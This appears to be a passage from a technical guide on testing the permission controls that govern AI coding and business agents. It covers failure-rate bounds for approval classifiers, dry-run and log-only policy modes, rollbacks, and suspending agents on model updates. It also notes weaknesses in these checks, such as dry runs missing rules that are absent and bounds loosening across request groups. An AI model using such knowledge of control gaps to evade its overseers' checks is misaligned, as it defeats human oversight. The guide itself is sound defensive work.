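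Tests of model-based decisions need to be repeated because the same request can get different answers. If an approval classifier allows a certain borderline call 90% of the time, two runs of that classifier will disagree on the call 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Before the team attributes drift to an update, it has to know how often runs of the old version disagree with each other.

*AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that sends 93% of requests to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced model update. With 100 requests each day, this drop is very unlikely to be chance. With only ten a day, the team might see nine routed correctly and then seven, which could easily happen without any change.

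For permission tests, the most common result is that nothing went wrong. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
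p ≈ 3/n          (when p is small)
```

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a classifier refuses a dangerous call in all 300 trials, its failure rate on such calls is probably below 1%. If it fails once in the 300 trials, the rate is probably below about 1.6%. The team has to choose the number of trials in advance, because repeating a failed series until one comes out clean makes these estimates meaningless.

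The bound also applies only to requests like those tested. Sending one request 300 times gives a bound for that request, while sending 300 different requests drawn at random from real work gives a bound for that kind of work, but not for an attacker's requests or a project in another programming language. *CASPER* (2026) automatically sorts test requests into groups with related meanings, since one failure may be chance and an overall average can hide a weakness in one kind of request. Getting an equally tight bound for each group takes more trials, however. If the team divides 300 trials equally among ten groups, each group gets 30 and its bound rises to about 10%.

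So how the team tests a row of its table should depend on what makes the decision. In Manual mode, one scripted attempt at the edit in row 9 is enough for each runtime version. In auto mode, the classifier decides on edits that the rules leave open, so the team would need dozens or hundreds of attempts. Row 4 needs only one attempt in either mode, because a deny rule applies before the classifier. To check whether a new model still runs the tests with `npm test`, the team also needs repeated runs, using real tasks and that model.

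### Dry runs and small releases

A dry run evaluates a policy on real traffic without blocking anything. Google's Agent Gateway, which controls the calls that agents on Google's cloud make to tools and other services, has a setting for this. By default, the gateway blocks every call that no access policy permits. According to Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway*, an owner can instead choose "Audit-only", which adds one line to the configuration:

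```
metadata:
  iapPolicyVersion: "V2"
  iamEnforcementMode: "DRY_RUN"
```

The gateway then lets all traffic through and logs whether the access policies would have allowed or blocked it. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* mentions a combined "would have been blocked" report. The owner corrects the policies until the report contains only calls that the gateway should block, then removes the line to start enforcement.

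Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* recommends a dry run for modified policies as well as new ones. But the dry-run setting suspends all the gateway's access policies, including those that already work, so an owner who wants to test one new rule should use a separate test gateway, as Google suggests.

Amazon's equivalent can apply to a single policy. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a policy in this mode never affects a decision, while active policies still block calls. AWS counts the requests on which the new policy would have changed the decision. If that count stays at zero, activating the policy won't block current traffic. AWS evaluates each trial policy with the active policies but without the other trial policies, so the count can mislead an owner who plans to activate two new policies that depend on each other. AWS also warns that some evaluations may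 be incomplete, and counts those separately.

A dry run is good at finding rules that are too strict, because real work includes many ordinary calls that a faulty rule would block. It is much weaker at finding missing rules. If the policy has no rule for the secrets file, the file won't appear in a report of calls the policy would have blocked. If no agent tries to read the file during the trial, it won't appear in other logs either. The denied rows of the test table have to cover such cases.

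The team can also dry-run a new hook by having it log its decisions without returning them. For a runtime update, the nearest equivalent is to install it for a few developers first. Their computers have saved approvals, personal settings and extensions that a clean test container lacks, so it helps to choose people with different setups. The team should then check the logs for calls that ran without a prompt but would have needed one before the update, rather than wait for complaints.

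To roll back a change, the team needs the old runtime, the native policy translated for it, and the old choice of model. The team has to restore all three together because the old runtime may ignore settings in the new policy file. It should also rehearse the rollback, because Knight Capital's attempt to return to its old code increased its losses. In AWS's system, an owner can return an active policy to log-only mode, which takes effect within seconds. This quickly fixes a rule that blocks too much, but it removes all of the rule's protection. If a classifier runs on a vendor's server, the team may have no old version to return to, in which case it can switch to a stricter mode, such as Manual.

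### Suspending agents at every model release

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) makes a stricter proposal for financial institutions, which is to stop an agent whenever its model changes. Agents at these institutions may approve credit or execute trades. The model's vendor can release a new version at any time, and the bank's change control wouldn't register it. The bank's system therefore regularly checks the current version on the vendor's servers. When the version changes, the system immediately suspends the agent and discards the record of its normal behavior. The agent returns only after it has passed all its tests again. The proposal allows no exceptions for the two higher of its three risk levels.

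For each agent, the tests require at least 500 samples of its reasoning if it is at the highest level, 200 at the middle level and 50 at the lowest. People have to review at least a tenth of these. If a bank runs ten agents of the highest level on one model, a new version of the model stops all ten at once, and people have to review at least 50 samples per agent, or 500 in total, before all ten can return. This review gives limited assurance, because even if all 50 reviewed samples for an agent are clean, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad runs is still about 6%.

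Nobody can postpone suspension, which is an advantage over a test that runs alongside normal work. Suspension also prevents damage while the team knows least about the new model. But Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework only in a simulation with 17 invented agents and artificial data, so we can't tell from their study how many real failures suspension would prevent or how long the agents would be out of service.

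The rule could also delay security fixes. A suspended agent isn't exposed to old faults, but if each new model means days without the agent, owners have a strong reason to stay on the old model for as long as the vendor offers it. They may then put off runtime updates that come with the new model, including repairs to permission checks. Suspension is also unnecessary while the old model is available, since the agent can keep using it while the team tests the new one.

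Full suspension therefore makes most sense when the vendor replaces a model without offering the old one, and when the agent can do serious harm through actions that no fixed rule limits. For its coding agent, the team only needs to suspend the decisions that depend on a model's judgment, because the deny rules and sandbox work the same way with every model. After an unexpected model change, the team could switch from auto mode to Manual mode during the day and to don't-ask mode overnight until the repeated tests finish. The agent could still edit `src` and run the tests, and security fixes to the runtime would not have to wait for the new model's test results.
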